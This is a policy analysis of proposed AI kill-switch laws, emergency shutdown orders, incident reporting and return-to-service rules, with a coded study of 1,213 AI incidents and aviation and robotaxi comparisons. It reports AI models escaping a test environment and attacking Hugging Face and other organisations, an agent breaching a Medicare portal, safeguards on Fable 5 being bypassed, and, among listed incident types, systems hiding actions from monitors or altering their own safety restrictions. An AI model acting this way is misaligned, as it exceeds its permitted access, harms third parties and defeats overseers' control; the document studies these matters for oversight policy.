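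The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others, for instance through a hosted service, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

Both thresholds have gaps. A company that started selling in January 2027 and earned $2 billion that year would not be covered by the bill until 2028. Because the cost test uses prevailing prices, a system could also stop being covered without changing. If cloud prices fell by 30% a year, a training run that cost $150 million would cost $105 million after one year and $73.5 million after two. The secretary would have to update both definitions every year, which could close these gaps if the department kept up with such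 changes.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The ability to suspend one pattern of use is probably the most valuable, since Anthropic couldn't separate one group of users from the rest and so had to switch Fable 5 off for everyone.

The bill also lists milder measures. A company might slow the system down, limit its computing power, disable one capability, or move a customer that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The sponsors' press release, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes these measures as a graduated framework that the bill would establish. Under the bill's text, however, the secretary only has to consider requiring them, and could still decide to require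 only an off switch. An emergency order would at least have to be proportionate.

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". Any of these would count, if it happened outside structured testing:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage.
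- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

The last item is very broad. It sets no minimum level of harm, and a customer-service agent that tried to lengthen its conversations might qualify. The damage item is narrower, and would rarely matter if the secretary could use the last one instead.

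The company would have 15 days from learning of an incident to report it. An order would take effect immediately, and the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could then object on this timetable:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Company asks the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary decides | 5 days after the petition |
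| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order | 60 days after the order |

A petition for reconsideration would not pause the order, and would count as refused if the secretary did not answer within five days. The order would have no expiry date, so once the secretary signed it, the system would stay off if the government did nothing, just as an unapproved drug stays off the market. A deadline after which the order lapsed, like the month Italy's data protection authority had to confirm its ChatGPT order, would put the burden back on the government. The bill gives these rights only to the developer, so a customer like Legion, whose business suffered from the Fable shutdown, would need another legal route.

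Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions. At the higher maximum, a company at the $500 million threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system if it defied an order for 25 days.

### Whether it would have covered Hugging Face

According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, a combination of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped from a closed environment during an internal test and attacked the data systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

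Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face and Fable 5 incidents. On its text, it may not cover either.

It is unclear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face incident, because every kind of covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test legally ended when the models got out, or that an environment they could leave was arguably never controlled. OpenAI could answer that its staff were still running a test, and that the bill neither defines "other structured testing" nor limits it to controlled environments. If the models broke in to finish the task they had been given, the company could add that it intended the goal, though not the method. The government's reading seems to me to fit the spirit of the bill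 better, but a judge could reasonably accept either.

The duty to report depends on the same definition, so if the breach was not a covered incident, OpenAI would not have had to tell the government about it or preserve the records.

Excluding tests is reasonable because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to find out what a model might do, and a law that treated every bad result as an incident would punish the companies that test most thoroughly. But one more sentence in the bill could limit the exclusion to what happens inside the test environment, by counting as an incident any event that affects a system or person outside the test.

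Even then, the secretary could have issued an emergency order only after the attack. OpenAI ran the models itself, so it presumably could have switched them off without an order once it noticed the attack. Reporting and preserved evidence would have been more useful in this case than the kill switch.

The Fable 5 case fits even less well. Amazon's researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards in what looks like testing, and nobody had shown that an incident had occurred. One supporter of the bill, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill uses the phrase "credible risk" in the passage on what companies must be able to do, not in the one on what the government may order. Under a literal reading, the government would have to wait for the harm before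 using the bill's powers, though it could still use export controls without waiting.

### Reviews, graded remedies and limits on training

Earlier American proposals focused on licences. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, suggested that developers might need licences for large computing clusters, for training and for deployment. He also warned that heavy rules could entrench a few powerful companies and that the government lacked people who understood the technology.

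Rasser would combine a review before release with an emergency power afterwards. A new agency, built around the Commerce Department's testing centre, would examine each frontier model for 30 days, with outside validation and written findings. If someone later reported a credible and acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then issue a temporary order, and would have to give a full written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline.

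Rasser's remedies rise with the danger:

| What the agency finds | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who misuse the model | Conditions on release, narrower access, more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | Emergency order, classified review, escalation to other agencies |

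Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough because the agency would check only one specific claim against results it already held from the earlier review, whereas developers spend months evaluating a whole frontier model. That is fairly convincing for a case like Amazon's bypass, which officials could have tried on weaker models over a weekend. It is less convincing for an agent that behaves strangely in one customer's software, because the agency might have no earlier result to compare it with.

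His timetable is also fairly loose, since a temporary order could last longer than the 18-day restrictions on Fable 5 before a written decision was due. His plan would improve on those restrictions through its graded remedies, under which a narrow jailbreak would have required a patch and the model would have kept running.

Another worry is that AI companies or politicians would come to control the agency. Rasser thinks the June shutdown was already a case of capture, because a competitor's private report led to it without any independent check. He would give the agency's leaders fixed terms, publish unclassified findings and fund the work publicly instead of through industry fees. A properly equipped testing centre would need an estimated $84 million to $100 million or so a year. His plan is still only an essay, and the 30-day review would be the kind of pre-release approval that the administration's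 executive order expressly avoided.

Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. A power over training could cover the risk that a model escapes during a test, which a release rule can't. But it would require officials to judge a model before it exists, with even less evidence than they have at launch.

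Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic could afford the compliance work more easily than a new competitor could, which was Smith's concern about licences. But the plan would also delay Anthropic's own models, so self-interest doesn't fully explain it.

In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have proposed the FRONTIER AI Act. Trahan told Nextgov that the Hugging Face attack showed the need for coherent federal standards that balance innovation and safety. Moran had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, before the attack became public. None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will control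 both houses, though a bill would normally still need the president's signature.

### Who tells the government

An authority can only act on incidents it knows about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

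A 15-day reporting rule would have shortened that delay, depending on when OpenAI noticed. But under the American bill, Australia might have waited just as long, because the report would go to the US homeland security secretary and the bill does not require anyone to tell the victim or a foreign government. It also exempts the information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws.

Europe had a similar experience with the Hugging Face breach. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to Yicai. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU, according to Uuk. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

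Companies have a reason not to report incidents if a report can lead to a shutdown. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year from its model, or about $55 million a day. If it reports an incident on day 90 instead of day 15, the bill's maximum penalty for the 75-day delay is $150 million. Three days offline would cost it more, about $165 million, even if the government was certain to find out about the delay. Milder remedies help because a company that expects a patch and some extra monitoring has less to fear from reporting than one that expects to lose the product.

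The government can look for other informants. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a complaint form, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. Victims are also useful informants. Hugging Face, for example, had no reason to protect OpenAI. But victims may not know which company's agent attacked them.

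Evaluators who work inside the companies might notice an incident much sooner. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

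The AI Office has powers that these evaluators lack, but it must ask each time for the access they already have. Having both doesn't guarantee effective supervision, since Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had both and the bank still failed. Europe may also find it hard to use the same evaluators. When the Commission appoints independent experts, it must take into account any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months, and the groups that know frontier models best tend to have such contracts.

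Amodei's outline would require companies to have inside evaluators. A law could also require these evaluators to report serious incidents to the authority at the same time as to the company, so that the decision would no longer lie with the business that might be shut down. The likely drawback is that engineers may say less to a colleague whose report could take their model offline.

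## What stopped harmful AI systems in 1,213 recorded incidents

The European Commission has had its powers over AI models for only four months, and Congress has passed none of the American bills, so evidence on how often anyone stops a harmful AI system has to come from older incidents. Perez analysed incidents from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. In about 80% of those incidents, nothing stopped the system.

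### How two language models coded the incidents

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then read reports on the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. For each incident, they had to decide:

- whether the AI system was central to the harm
- what stopped the system, if anything did
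- whether a stop was available, and if not, what was missing

The first question removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. Where the models disagreed, Perez decided the case himself or applied rules he had registered beforehand. Under the last of these rules, he settled close calls against his own argument, for instance by assuming that a stop had occurred.

Perez did not count an apology, a later patch or a lawsuit as a stop. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping mall in California ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez recorded no stop because the harm was already over. But he counted Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The difference between these two cases is hard to see, and a looser definition would have raised the number of recorded stops.

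| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| The company withdrew it | 76 | 6.3% |
| An agency or government order | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 2.6% |

Public authorities stopped 99 systems, about 8% of the total. Companies sometimes acted quickly on their own. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its first racist posts. Built-in stops, which come closest to a "kill switch", were the rarest kind. A built-in stop that works in time may leave no harm to report, so their rarity doesn't show that they work badly.

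More autonomous systems were stopped more often. The share stopped was 18% for simple tools, 23% for systems that assist a human decision, and 32% for agentic systems, which include driverless cars and patrolling robots as well as AI agents. The data don't show why, but one possible reason is that driverless cars often need a permit, which an authority can suspend. If so, approval before release also makes it easier to intervene later.

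### Missing authority and missing technology

A stop was possible, at least in principle, in all 1,213 incidents, but 972 had none. In 340 of those, a stop was available but nobody used it. The other 632 lacked something needed for a stop, which Perez classified as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and as technology in 126.

His main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. American courts used it for years after critics documented its errors and racial bias, and no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. An example of missing technology is the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky, killing the driver.

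The balance reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems.

| Type of incident | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share with authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic system | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human | 34 | 25 | 58% |
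| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

A new power to order a suspension would help with a biased scoring program. It would do little about a robot that nobody can stop in time, unless the law also required, before release, that the manufacturer build in a way to stop it. European trading rules already combine the two by requiring firms to have a kill function before they let an algorithm trade.

The table is weak evidence about AI agents that run only as software. Only six of the 30 agentic systems with missing technology were software agents, and most of the others were vehicles and robots. Of the 51 physical harms with missing technology, 18 involved chatbots, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. Perez found only two systems that resisted being stopped: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept bringing up one political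 topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The attack on Hugging Face happened too late to be included in the data.

### How reliable the numbers are

The finding that 80% of incidents had no stop is more reliable than the split between authority and technology. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop was possible. Perez's chance-corrected scores, 0.46 and 0.32, imply that the models would have agreed about 63% and 41% of the time by chance. But of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically on every question, 83% had no stop, close to the overall result.

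Perez also checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, and corrected five. These corrections show that two models from rival companies can make the same mistake, but they don't give an error rate for the whole set, because he picked hard cases.

The finding about missing authority depends heavily on one rule. Both models had instructions to treat deepfakes and similar AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, because victims mainly lacked a right to have it removed. Perez tested this by recoding 78 cases classified under a related rule. Counting them all as technical gaps lowers the share of cases with missing authority from 80% to 68%. But both models cited the deepfake rule in 249 of the 506 cases with missing authority. Recoding all 249 as technical gaps would leave 257 of 632 cases, or 41%, making missing technology the more common problem.

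The rule is still reasonable. Nobody can reliably screen out every deepfake in advance, but a platform can delete one when a victim asks. American law has required platforms to do this for intimate images since May 2026, so some of the missing authority now exists.

Reporting bias affects all of these figures. People are more likely to report public harms such as deepfakes than a system that was quietly switched off in time, so the true share of dangerous systems that are stopped is probably higher than 20%.

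The database also can't show whether approval before release works better than later intervention, because a harm that approval prevents never enters it. Suppose developers propose 100 dangerous systems, approval blocks 90, and authorities later stop two of the ten that get through. The database would contain ten incidents and show a stop rate of 20%, even though approval and later intervention together had stopped 92 of the 100. The results don't show how long the 241 stops took or how many of them were mistakes.

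### Seven binding rules among forty

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies to find out who has the authority to stop an AI system. Only seven contain a binding rule that lets an authority order a system stopped, requires a company to stop it, or requires a built-in way to stop it. They are the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and a California law.

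This count makes such rules look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the 40 are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and another 12 are international agreements, technical standards and corporate policies, most of which are not binding. Seven of the remaining 15 national and regional instruments have a binding rule.

Some of the seven are narrow, though. California requires an AI provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the label that marks content as AI-made, but everyone else can keep using the system. Only the EU, Vietnam and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system that is already in use, and the EU leaves stopping it to the organisation using the system and the person overseeing it.

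Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. The head of any central government agency may request a shutdown, without first investigating, to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that developers build a shutdown function, so a company that receives a request might not have one. The law also doesn't specify which agency should act. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

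Vietnam's law, which took effect in March 2026, assigns responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension or recall. For a transition period of 12 to 18 months, officials can also stop a system that hasn't caused an incident if they find a risk of serious harm, but only if it was already running when the law took effect.

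All of these rules are written as if a system had one place where somebody could stop it. An AI agent may use one company's model, a second company's program and a third company's servers. If the model stops responding, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the second company shuts down the program, someone may restart it elsewhere. None of the 40 instruments covers the servers or the processors. Perez proposes emergency orders that would apply to the companies running this hardware, and a delay before certain actions become final, for example by holding a payment before it settles.

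None of the instruments specifies who may let a stopped system return, or on what evidence. Regulators of aircraft and driverless cars have had to answer both questions.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and lifted the order 20 months later (FlightGlobal, 2020). It acted within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. But it had let the aircraft fly for more than four months after the first crash, and China and Europe grounded it before the FAA did.

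The grounding order set no date for the aircraft's return. In August 2020 the FAA proposed a list of repairs, including new flight-control software and changes to the flight manual, in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). After considering public comments, it made the repairs compulsory on 18 November, the same day it lifted the grounding and set minimum training for pilots.

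Airlines still could not fly the aircraft immediately. They had to complete the repairs "before further flight" (Federal Register, 2020), and the FAA had to approve each American operator's revised training programme (AIN, *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max*, 2020). The aircraft's return depended on fixing the known danger and on the FAA checking the fix, not on finishing the accident investigation.

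### Why Cruise's robotaxis never came back

General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, faced a vaguer condition. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then moved another 20 feet as it tried to pull over with the person still underneath.

The next day, Cruise showed officials a video that ended at the first stop. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned about the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) suspended Cruise's commercial permit with immediate effect, and the DMV suspended its driverless testing permit the same day. Cruise could get a hearing within 21 days of requesting one, but the suspension would continue in the meantime.

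To return, Cruise had to show that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". The suspension had no set time limit, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The order listed two deficiencies. One was that the cars might not respond safely after hitting someone, which engineers could fix and test. The other was that Cruise had misrepresented the crash, and the order did not explain how a company could correct that.

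Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). The suspension doesn't fully explain that decision, because General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. The DMV had good reason to distrust Cruise. In November 2024, the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to KSL's *GM to stop funding development of Cruise robotaxis*.

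Even before the crash, the DMV had wanted a milder option than suspending or revoking permits, the only penalties it could impose. In August 2023 Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Under rules adopted in April 2026, the DMV can limit a company's fleet, area or hours of operation, or require a safety driver. The company can then ask the DMV to lift the restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem, so a company in Cruise's position could now return in stages.

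### What an AI developer has to show

Two of the AI shutdowns described earlier differed sharply in what they told the developer.

| | 737 MAX | Cruise | ChatGPT in Italy | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for return | Listed repairs and pilot training | "Appropriate action" | Seven listed changes | None stated |
| When the authority set them | Proposed after 17 months | In the order | 12 days after the order | Never publicly |
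| Time out of service | 20 months | Permanent | About four weeks | 19 days |

Anthropic's models returned much as Boeing's aircraft did, after a fix and a government check, with access restored in stages, although Perez observes that no law required those steps. Anthropic had to find out in private what would satisfy officials, and customers could not estimate how long they would wait.

Perez wants every emergency order to give reasons, list the conditions for return, and name who will certify that they have been met. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary. The conditions for return may be hard to write on the day of the order, since the FAA took 17 months just to propose its list of repairs. An order issued within a day of a warning could instead name the official who will decide and set a deadline for publishing the conditions.
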